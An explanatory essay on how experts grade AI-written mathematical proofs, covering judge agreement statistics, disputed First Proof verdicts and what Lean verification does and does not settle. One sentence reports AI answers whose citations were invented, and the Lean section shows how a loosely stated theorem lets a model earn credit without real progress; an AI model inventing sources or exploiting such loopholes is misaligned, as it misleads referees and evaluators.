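One remedy is to have authors write down their expectations before they see any answers, as First Proof's contributors did. Readers can see that Milojević and Sudakov did not lower their expectations to suit 3A, because they had already written that proving the inequality for every *p* up to 1/3 might be as hard as fully resolving the 40-year-old conjecture. But they didn't state how much partial progress would deserve a pass, and the verdict on 3A depended on that. For an open-ended question, that threshold would be the most useful thing to record in advance.

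Another remedy is to have someone else judge the answers. Although the answers had anonymous labels, First Proof's referees were not fully independent of the authors. The authors had suggested the referees, and the editors used the authors' quick opinions to help decide how many referees should read each answer. Schwartz, whose own uncredited work was at issue in problem 2, was evidently one of that problem's referees, although a correct answer could not fail for missing credit alone. To reduce a different kind of conflict of interest, contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

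Fully independent referees would have avoided the first problem, but they can't say what the author meant. UQ's reviewer had this difficulty with the integral. So it seems best to ask the author what a question means before any model attempts it.

Automatic screening is not enough for this. UQ's filter used o4-mini with instructions to reject questions that had more than one reasonable interpretation. The integral question passed, although a mathematician later couldn't tell what the word "directly" allowed. The statistics question also passed, although it asked for "any insight" into the general case.

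A more careful audit can catch some of these problems. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, considered including Vaught's conjecture, from mathematical logic. The conjecture is that a certain count is never strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of real numbers, which are both infinite. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, is that no size exists between those two. Anyone who assumes the hypothesis can therefore prove the conjecture immediately, at least as the source had worded it. The reviewers dropped the problem before a model could get credit for that one-line argument.

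*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problem statements written in Lean, includes easy special cases and known variants next to the open problems. If someone disproves an easy case that ought to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. Checking easy cases would also help with questions written in ordinary prose. For Erdős Problem 728, trying *a* = *n* takes one line and shows that the wording needs another condition.

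Question authors could do much of this themselves by specifying which reading of the question they mean, listing answers that would be too easy, and saying how much progress would count. A referee could then judge whether the answer is correct, and the author could separately record whether it helped. The *Interstellar* answer would then have been recorded as useful to the poster, with its physics still unchecked.

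## How far experts agree and how often verdicts are overturned

Clarifying a question removes one cause of conflicting verdicts, but competent referees can still disagree about whether an answer is right. Several projects have given the same answers to more than one judge and measured how often the judges agreed. They report agreement rates of 56% to 92%, but these figures are hard to compare because they depend on the grading scale and on how many of the answers were right.

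### Agreement that chance would produce

Nie and colleagues asked people to judge 25 answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had given to UQ questions, and compared their verdicts with those of the AI validator:

| | People passed | People rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validator passed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The two agreed on 23 of 25 answers, or 92%. But 22 of the 23 were rejections, and two judges who reject nearly everything will usually agree even if neither of them reads the answers. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

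kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each passed answers at random, at their own pass rate. Here both would pass an answer with probability 0.12 × 0.04 = 0.005, and both would reject it with probability 0.88 × 0.96 = 0.845. Chance agreement is therefore 0.85, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The guide describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong.

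With so few answers, one verdict can change kappa a lot. If the people had rejected the one answer they passed, observed and chance agreement would both have been 88%, and kappa would have been 0. Nie and colleagues also report 100% agreement on the answers from o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the people and the validator rejected all of those answers. Chance agreement is therefore also 100%, which leaves kappa undefined (0 divided by 0). These verdicts don't test whether the validator can recognise a right answer.

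Kappa can also be low for careful judges, because it drops when nearly all items deserve the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed 908 comments from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They agreed on whether a comment was correct 85.8% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.28. Agreement was similar for comments by human reviewers (84.7%) and AI reviewers (87.6%), but kappa was 0.12 for the human comments and 0.47 for the AI comments. Kappa was probably so low for the human comments because the scientists judged about nine in ten of them correct, so chance alone would produce about 83% agreement.

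The same study also reports Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.82 for the 908 comments. For UQ's 25 Gemini answers, AC1 would be 0.91, against a kappa of 0.47. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one could be badly misled, so the table of verdicts is more useful than either.

### Mathematicians judging the same argument

In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They were testing whether, as people outside mathematics often assume, a proof is either valid or not and any competent mathematician can tell which.

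The argument starts from the standard formula for the integral of *x*ᵏ, which works for every *k* except −1, where it would divide by zero. With a suitable constant of integration, the formula becomes (*x*ᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* + 1). This approaches ln *x* as *k* approaches −1, and the argument's conclusion is that the integral of 1/*x* is therefore ln *x*.

The conclusion is correct, but the argument assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. That is false in general, so a strict reader would want a reason why it holds here. It holds because *x*ᵏ approaches 1/*x* uniformly between any two fixed positive numbers.

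About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument and three quarters rejected it. At those rates, two of them picked at random would agree only about 60% of the time. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most kept their verdict. This suggests that many thought a proof at this level could leave the step out, rather than that they had simply overlooked the gap.

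The study used a single argument with a well-placed gap, so it shows that standards differ but not how often that would change a verdict. A research proof leaves out far more steps than a calculus exercise, which gives referees more chances to disagree. However, specialists in one narrow field may have more similar standards than 109 mathematicians from many fields.

An author's name can also affect how persuasive an argument seems. In three experiments reported in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) found that, in some situations, both students and research mathematicians were more persuaded by an argument when it carried an expert's name than when it was anonymous. One of the arguments was an informal case by the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers that the decimal expansion of π contains a million sevens in a row. The researchers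 suggest that the name matters only if readers are already unsure about the argument. If so, anonymous grading should matter most for borderline proofs and little for obviously broken ones. The experiments did not test whether a label such as "written by AI" makes a judge more or less lenient.

### Double-graded AI proofs

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. For about a tenth of the 5,062 proofs, two judges each graded the proof as correct or incorrect, and they agreed 90.4% of the time.

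In the corpus, 43% of the proofs are correct. If the double-graded proofs are typical, chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80. The raw agreement is slightly lower than in UQ's table of Gemini answers, but it is much better evidence that the judges can tell right from wrong.

Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often a single judge errs. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

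0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²,

which gives a *p* of about 5%. The estimate depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 5% of the proofs contain a flaw that every judge misses, and that judges err independently 5% of the time on the rest. Agreement would still be about 91%, but almost 10% of the verdicts would be wrong.

Conditions in this project also favoured agreement. Most problems came from high-school competitions, the judges had official solutions when these were available, and they had helped write the grading guidelines. They could decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted, which probably removed some of the proofs most likely to divide them. For much of the project they saw an AI-written list of possible problems with each proof, which could have steered two judges towards the same errors. After introducing the lists, the team found no significant change in how often the judges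 agreed with the AI model that wrote them, which is some reassurance.

Experts agree much less about research-level proofs. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 77 problems, 23 of which their authors classed as open research questions. Each problem's author normally grades the answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To test this grading, several people independently graded answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of grades.

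The two grades matched in 56.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.40, and were within one point in 89.6%. In the remaining 15 or so pairs, the graders were at least two points apart, so one might have judged a solution complete when the other saw only minor progress. A four-point scale gives graders more ways to disagree than a choice between correct and incorrect, so some of the drop in agreement from the Open Proof Corpus is due to the scale.

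Schmitt and colleagues looked into the discrepancies and found that the second grader sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because they didn't know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies. The team expects the problem's author to make this mistake less often, since the author usually knows the literature better. First Proof's referees caught the opposite problem, in which the citations were invented.

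Graders also agreed more about whether an answer was right than about what was wrong with it. Excluding cases where either grader was unsure, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the model had reached the correct result, but only 66.7% on whether its logic was flawed. So counts of error types are probably less reliable than counts of right and wrong conclusions.

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training to grade more than 1,300 AI proofs of university-level problems. They assigned two graders to each problem where possible and brought in a third to settle disagreements. This gives every proof a single grade, which is convenient for testing AI graders, but the final grade doesn't show whether the first two experts agreed.

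Outside mathematics, *HERA* (2026) tested a physics AI agent that takes measurements on quantum devices. Two experts graded 212 items from the agent's claims. They agreed exactly on 64.8% of the 145 items that both considered possible to judge. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.38. Only nine of the 51 disagreements were between correct and wrong, and the grades in the other 42 were half as far apart.

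The two experts disagreed more sharply about which items an expert could judge. The first called 24 items unverifiable and the second called 51, but both gave that label to only 8 items. The first expert marked 32 of the second's 51 unverifiable items as correct. An agreement rate that leaves out unverifiable items would not count these disagreements.

### When two panels grade the same work

A panel's verdict should be more stable than one person's, because each judge's mistakes have less influence. First Proof's second batch allows a rough test of this. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared their own AI system with the four that First Proof had tested. They recruited and paid ten mathematicians to grade the answers. At least three graded each problem, without seeing system names, and they used First Proof's pass mark. The run costs match the official ones, so the new panel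 apparently graded the same answers.

| System | First Proof's verdicts | Zhao and colleagues' panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 passed | 7 of 10 passed |
| UCLA system | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

ProofCouncil's extra pass may be for problem 6, the only one missing from its official run. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system's developers leave that problem out of their comparison, which lowers ChatGPT's official total to 4 of 9.

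At least four of the 20 verdicts on the UCLA system and ChatGPT must have changed between panels, so the panels agreed on at most 80% of them and kappa can't be higher than 0.6. ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT also grew from one problem to four. Zhao and colleagues had an interest in the result, since the same panel graded their own system and passed eight of its ten answers. The panel didn't see system names, but a mathematician who had already read the published answers could have recognised them.

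Machine learning conferences have run larger experiments of this kind. In 2014 the conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. When the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, 77% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.39. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023), who analysed the second experiment, estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Referees who judge only correctness should agree more often, because these committees were also choosing the most interesting papers, and people's views on what is interesting vary a lot.

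### Verdicts that changed in February 2026

The first batch of First Proof had no official grades, so companies published, and later revised, their own estimates of how many of their answers were correct. When OpenAI shared its answers on February 14, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

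By February 20, OpenAI had withdrawn its claim about problem 2, leaving its claims about problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It said several other answers were still under review. For some problems, OpenAI had chosen the best of a few attempts. It had also asked its model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, so people were sometimes judging an answer that had already been revised.

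Zhao and colleagues' panel later graded the first batch too. It counted an answer as correct or incorrect only if all of its experts agreed, and as inconclusive otherwise:

| Source of answers | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues' system | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (Google DeepMind), 6 answers | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's submissions | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
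| OpenAI Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |

So at least two of the five answers that OpenAI still favoured did not convince every expert. They may be correct, because one hesitant expert was enough for a verdict of "inconclusive". If the unanimous verdicts are right, OpenAI's true total could be anywhere from three to seven.

The experts unanimously rejected 29 of the 30 answers in the last three rows, but they were unanimous on only six of OpenAI's ten. Bad answers are easy to agree on, so any agreement rate that includes many of them will be higher than the rate for disputed answers, which decide a strong system's score.

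In Google DeepMind's account, one of these arguments was about the answer to problem 8. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of their agent, A and B, on different Gemini models. Both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. The team then chose a preferred answer to each of the six and asked mathematicians whether it was publishable after minor revisions. The experts unanimously said yes for five of the answers, and most said yes for the answer to problem 8.

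Problem 8 is Mohammed Abouzaid's question about smoothing a surface with edges and corners. Three outside specialists had judged version B's answer correct before the deadline. Then a mathematician at Google expressed reservations, so the team sought more opinions, bringing the total to seven, from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five called the proof correct, and two, including one specialist, called it incomplete.

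None of the seven said the proof contained an error. Most thought parts of it were vague, and one critic said the weakest point was where the smoothing near the corners has to extend along the edges. Abouzaid had expected trouble at about the same place in the model answers he tested himself. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much revision counts as minor.

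If the team had stopped after the first three specialists, the verdict would have been unanimous. Three people picked at random from the seven would all accept the proof 29% of the time, accept it by two to one 57% of the time, and reject it by two to one 14% of the time. So the published verdict on an answer like this one depends partly on which specialists the organisers ask. Zhao and colleagues' panel was also unanimous on five of Aletheia's six answers, and the exception may well be problem 8 again.

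The other disputed answers from Aletheia were easier to resolve. Problem 5 asked for a definition of a "slice filtration" and a theorem about it. Version B used an older meaning of the term, so the reviewers classed its answer as a misinterpretation and didn't check the mathematics further. Experts also noted that the problem's wording was ambiguous.

Version A's answer to problem 7 had a real error. It relied on the Euler characteristic, which for a shape built from finitely many pieces is a count in which some pieces are added and others subtracted. If a symmetry pairs off all the pieces, this number is even. Version A used this rule without showing that its shape could be built from finitely many pieces, and the rule can fail for shapes that can't. Version B's answer to the same problem convinced all three experts.

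A judge could also have objected to an answer to problem 7 for a bad reason. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests an AI proof checker on both Aletheia answers. It points out that specialists assume the groups in this problem are *linear*, meaning that matrices can represent them. Not all such groups are linear, so anyone checking a proof without knowing this convention may report the assumption as a flaw. The researchers had to add the linearity condition to version A's answer before they could test whether their checker would find the real error.

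### Errors in expert-written answer keys

An answer key is also a set of expert verdicts, and later readers sometimes overturn them. Schmitt and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the key's answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and may not behave like a noble gas. Someone could still defend the answer because oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, so the dispute is partly about what the question means.

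The 30% figure doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where a reader can often check an answer by calculation instead of searching for conflicting experiments. But mathematical answer keys can also be wrong. *Theoria* describes an AI system that certified nine answers conflicting with an exam's key, even though the researchers used a cleaned-up version of the exam. They asked four AI judges to assess each conflict. On one question, two judges supported the key and two supported the system's answer. On another, two supported the key and two called the question ambiguous. AI judges can't settle who was right, but a question that divides them is worth having a specialist recheck.

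Wrong answer keys also affect tests of the judges. UQ's validator test used this exam's key for 500 questions. If, hypothetically, 5% of those reference answers were wrong, any right answer to those 25 questions would be counted as wrong, and accepting one would lower a validator's measured precision.

### Which disagreements more referees can settle

Adding referees helps most when one judge has missed an error. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus arose this way, and that clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them. Another example is OpenAI's withdrawn answer to problem 2, in which specialists found a flaw that had been there from the start.

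How the referees combine their views matters a lot, though. Suppose each referee independently has a 60% chance of noticing a fatal error. With three referees, at least one will notice it 94% of the time, but at least two will notice it only 65% of the time. A majority vote is therefore hardly better than a single referee. If the one who sees the error can show it to the others, the panel gets most of the benefit of having three people. Discussion also helps when a referee wrongly rejects an answer because they don't know a cited theorem, since a colleague who knows it can point them to the source.

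Extra referees are less useful when the dispute is about how complete a proof has to be. The calculus study's 109 judges still disagreed, and most of those who heard the objection kept their verdict. Asking four more people about Aletheia's problem 8 revealed a split that the first three had not shown, but it didn't settle which verdict was right. Organisers could help by setting a rule beforehand, such as First Proof's later test of whether a referee would trust a fix without seeing it, though even that rule left some borderline cases. They could also ask the author for the missing detail, which would end the dispute if the author can supply it in a page.

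When referees can read a question in different ways, adding more referees can be misleading. Ten specialists may all follow the same convention and agree, while the asker meant something else. The asker could resolve this by clarifying the question in one sentence.

Agreement between judges is good evidence of correctness only to the extent that they could have caught different mistakes. Referees in the same field learned from similar textbooks and tend to trust the same standard results, so they may all miss the same false step. The poster and the PhD candidate both did so with UQ's statistics question.

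Similar answers can also come from a common source. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda writes that two AI systems solved her First Proof problem with the same technique and that neither cited a source for it. The similarity made her suspect that both had taken the technique from the literature, and she eventually found the publication. Both solutions were correct, but if the published technique had contained a mistake, both systems could have repeated it, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

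Nobody knows how often expert verdicts on AI answers are wrong, because people mostly recheck answers that somebody has announced as correct. In February, OpenAI withdrew one of six claims within a week. It also withdrew three of its October proofs within days.

Errors in some accepted proofs also take much longer than a week to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. The theorem is true, but nobody proved it until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more cases than any referee could work through by hand.

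## What machine-checked proofs settle and what they leave to experts

A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem could not have passed, because one of its steps doesn't follow from the others. AI models now write many of their proofs for such programs, most often in the language Lean. Once a program accepts a proof, referees no longer need to check each step, but they still have to decide whether the theorem in the Lean file answers the original question, whether it is new and whether it matters.

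### What Lean checks

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Mathematicians have never written their papers this way, as Nesterov points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). Lean's rules look different from Hilbert's, but they make the same idea practical:

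1. A person or a model writes the statement of the theorem in Lean. The definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics, or the writer adds new ones.
2. The writer supplies a proof, usually as short commands that Lean expands into elementary inferences.
3. A small program called the kernel checks each inference. If one fails, Lean rejects the proof.

A writer can leave out a proof step by typing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, or by adding the missing claim as a new axiom. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a complete certificate contains neither. Even then, according to Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026), the check establishes the formal statement only relative to the axioms and assumptions used.

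Somebody also has to run the check, which can be hard for a long proof. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He refused to claim anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, which took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard describes this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He also mentions a recent bug in Lean's kernel that affected *soundness*, the guarantee that Lean never accepts a proof of something false. Running a second, independently written checker would reduce that risk.

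Writing a formal proof used to take much longer than refereeing an ordinary one. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze wanted verified, took a team just over 19 months, ending in July 2022. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, October 2026) reports that Armstrong and his collaborators used AI to formalize a 145-page research paper in about 36 hours. That is closer to the time First Proof's referees spent on a few answers.

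### When the formal statement is too easy

Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that reads like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This particular mistake does little harm, because no proof of a false statement will compile and the writer will eventually notice.

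A mistake that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They write that for every *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. So 101 − 997 = 0, and the condition holds whenever *p* is smaller than *q*. A model could then write a valid proof in a few lines, using only the fact that there are infinitely many primes, without making any progress on the twin prime conjecture.

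The original question can also be vague, and checking a proof can't settle what the question means. Aristotle's first proof of Erdős Problem 728 was in Lean, so its logic was not in doubt, but the forum participants still classed it as a partial result once they had agreed on what Erdős meant.

How hard it is to check a statement depends mostly on how many of its definitions are already in Mathlib, which human experts have checked carefully. These figures are from October and November 2026:

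| Theorem | What a reader has to check in the statement |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | 9 lines, using Mathlib's own definition of the function |
| Axiom's classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| The Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines that the statement relies on |

Reviewers could deal with 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis within a day, probably because the statement was short. They would have had to compile the proof and read the statement, but not read the proof itself.

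The classification theorem is a harder case. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, and an AI wrote the definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition that is too broad, since a list that covers too much is easier to prove complete.

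### OpenAI's October release

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten results with a Lean certificate for each. The company wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. The October 6 release was far larger and less complete.

| Count | Date |
| --- | --- |
| 722 papers on 372 problems | October 6 |
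| 3 papers withdrawn | October 7 |
| 63% of the problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases, by OpenAI's account | October 10 |
| 42% with a complete Lean certificate | October 10 |
| 14 other proofs repaired | October 10 |
| About 45% of the papers with some Lean code | November 12 |
| About 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code where the code omits the paper's main theorem | November 12 |

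The percentages are hard to compare because some are shares of problems and others are shares of papers. But if OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and only 42% had a complete certificate, at least a fifth of the problems had a claimed full solution that no program had completely checked.

The withdrawn preprints had no Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page proof on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, also relies on two other new results in the release, which nobody had confirmed by October 10.

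Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects the first responses of mathematicians, who began with the problems they knew. Henry Wilton counted at least 13 problems on the list that he cared about a lot. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months, and said the write-ups varied wildly in quality. Somebody outside OpenAI replicated the Lean check of the zeta function result within days, a much smaller job than refereeing the 199-page paper.

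Comparing the papers with their Lean code took longer. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard reported the 38 or so mismatches in the table. One is paper 194, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title would think Lean had checked much more than it had. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believed the paper on the homotopy hypothesis had the same problem.

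Buzzard says that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and it seems to him that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. He also has no reason to think that the tests nobody has run yet will fail. So for each of the 38 mismatches, an expert still has to check the theorem by reading a paper, but the mismatch doesn't show that the theorem is wrong.

*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that Martin Vechev and his colleagues at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies between papers and code in work by OpenAI, Axiom and others. In several cases, the code proved the result by a different method from the paper's. The group built a system called HumanLean to produce formal proofs that people can compare with the text. Human reviewers found no mismatches in the nine papers it formalized, but with so few papers, the true rate of mismatches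 could still be as high as about 28%.

### A proved theorem with an unchecked paper

Some differences between the code and the paper matter more than others. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but that he worries less if the proof differs from the paper's, as long as the result still holds.

OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, that "blows up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument. Ten days later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there seemed to be little doubt that the solution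 was correct, although the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

These two assessments are compatible. A Lean proof of the right statement establishes the theorem even if the accompanying paper contains a wrong argument for it, but it does not check the paper. First Proof's referees graded written arguments, so a Lean proof that used a different argument would have shown them that an answer's conclusion was true, but not that the answer deserved a pass. Someone who wants to learn the method from the paper also can't rely on such a proof to show that the written argument is correct.

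Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text into formal language, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary prose is harder than the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. This suggests that no program will completely take over the work of comparing papers with Lean files. But the result concerns the worst case across all texts, so it doesn't rule out a specialist comparing one paper with one Lean file.

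The formal statement can also be narrower than the publicised claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published work narrowed the claim in ways the original announcement had not. A journalist or benchmark organiser who relied on the announcement would have recorded the wrong result, even if the Lean proof was flawless.

### Whether a proved theorem is new or useful

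Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether its result is new. That takes a literature search, and working out where the ideas came from often takes someone who has used them. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned by how creatively the model had used it. A reader who didn't know his papers might have credited the model with inventing the trick.

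Confirming that a theorem is correct also adds little when nobody doubted it. Avigad and colleagues think that Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value as code. They also describe a team that was formalizing a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company, Math, Inc., produced an AI-written version. The team found cleaning up that code more trouble than starting again. Avigad and colleagues value a formal proof for what mathematicians can build with it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) similarly expects the October results to lead to all sorts of new work if the relevant mathematicians come to understand the ideas.

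Most readers will not check a Lean proof themselves. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes Lean-verified claims but considers this basically an appeal to authority. That seems right, though Lean is a better authority than most because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

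### Open problems whose answers a program can test

Evaluators can also avoid checking long proofs by choosing problems whose answers a program can test, as Epoch AI does in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would suit such a benchmark.

Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in large enough structures, shows both the appeal and the limits of machine checking. One question is whether the lines joining every pair of 43 points can each be coloured red or blue so that no five points have all ten lines between them in the same colour. If a model proposes a colouring, a program can check all 962,598 groups of five points in seconds. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the colouring or how well it explained it.

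Suppose the model answers that no such colouring exists. The program then has no colouring to check, and it can't try them all because 903 lines allow 2⁹⁰³ colourings. The model would have to give a proof, which a referee or Lean would have to check. A benchmark that accepts only colourings will therefore fail every model, however good, if no such colouring exists.

Problems of this kind are a minority of research mathematics. Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, as counterexamples, and a program couldn't test all of those. For example, one result is that the Borel conjecture fails in dimension 4. A counterexample to that conjecture is a pair of shapes that share certain properties but are not equivalent, and showing this takes a proof. A program also can't test answers to requests for a theory, an explanation or a good definition.

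The test also needs checking, because whoever writes the program can misstate the problem as easily as someone stating it in Lean. This is one reason to have a mathematician confirm each solution, as Epoch AI does.

### Why applied statistics stays with human judges

Lean can check theorems in statistics, including the coverage guarantee of the Clopper–Pearson interval for a defect rate. The formal theorem would assume that the items are independent. Lean would check only that the guarantee follows from the theorem's assumptions, not whether the items on a particular production line are independent.

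When data are missing, a lot can depend on such an assumption. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 randomly chosen people for their income, and the 600 who reply earn $40,000 on average. If the other 400 also average $40,000, so does the whole group. If they average $60,000, the average for the whole group is 0.6 × 40,000 + 0.4 × 60,000 = $48,000. The 600 replies are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which case is true. A model could give a correct Lean proof that the average of the replies is a good estimate when replying has nothing to do with income, but in the second case that estimate would still be $8,000 too low. To judge whether the assumption holds, an expert would want to know why people didn't reply.

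A program can settle some practical questions in statistics. If the aim is prediction, an evaluator can hide part of the data, have each model predict it and count the errors. But the model that predicts best may not answer the research question. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, and a researcher wants to know how well it works. Adding each patient's blood pressure after treatment to the model will probably improve its predictions of the hidden data. It can also shrink the drug's estimated effect towards zero, because the model then compares patients with the same blood pressure and so removes the change by which the drug works. A formal proof of the model's mathematical properties wouldn't reveal this problem.

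A statistician would notice because they know what the researcher is asking and when the measurements took place. The formula contains neither fact, and the data file may omit the timing. An AI model could prompt the researcher for both and give good advice, but someone would still have to judge whether the advice suited the study. To get a verdict on questions like these, an evaluator has to find a person who understands the application, and accept that two such people may disagree.

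## Turning verdicts into a capability score

A capability score is usually the number of answers that judges accepted, divided by the number of problems. Both numbers depend on decisions that have little to do with the model, such as where to set the pass mark, which answers to judge, and how to count unanswered problems. Judges' mistakes also affect the score. Simple arithmetic shows that some of these effects are larger than the gaps between models' scores.

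### Moving the pass mark

In First Proof's second batch, the top two of the four grades counted as passes. The editors' decisions also show how many of the ten problems each system would have solved under a stricter or more lenient rule:

| System | Flawless only | Minor revisions allowed | Major revisions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA system | 1 | 5 | 6 |
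| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one system | 3 | 7 | 9 |

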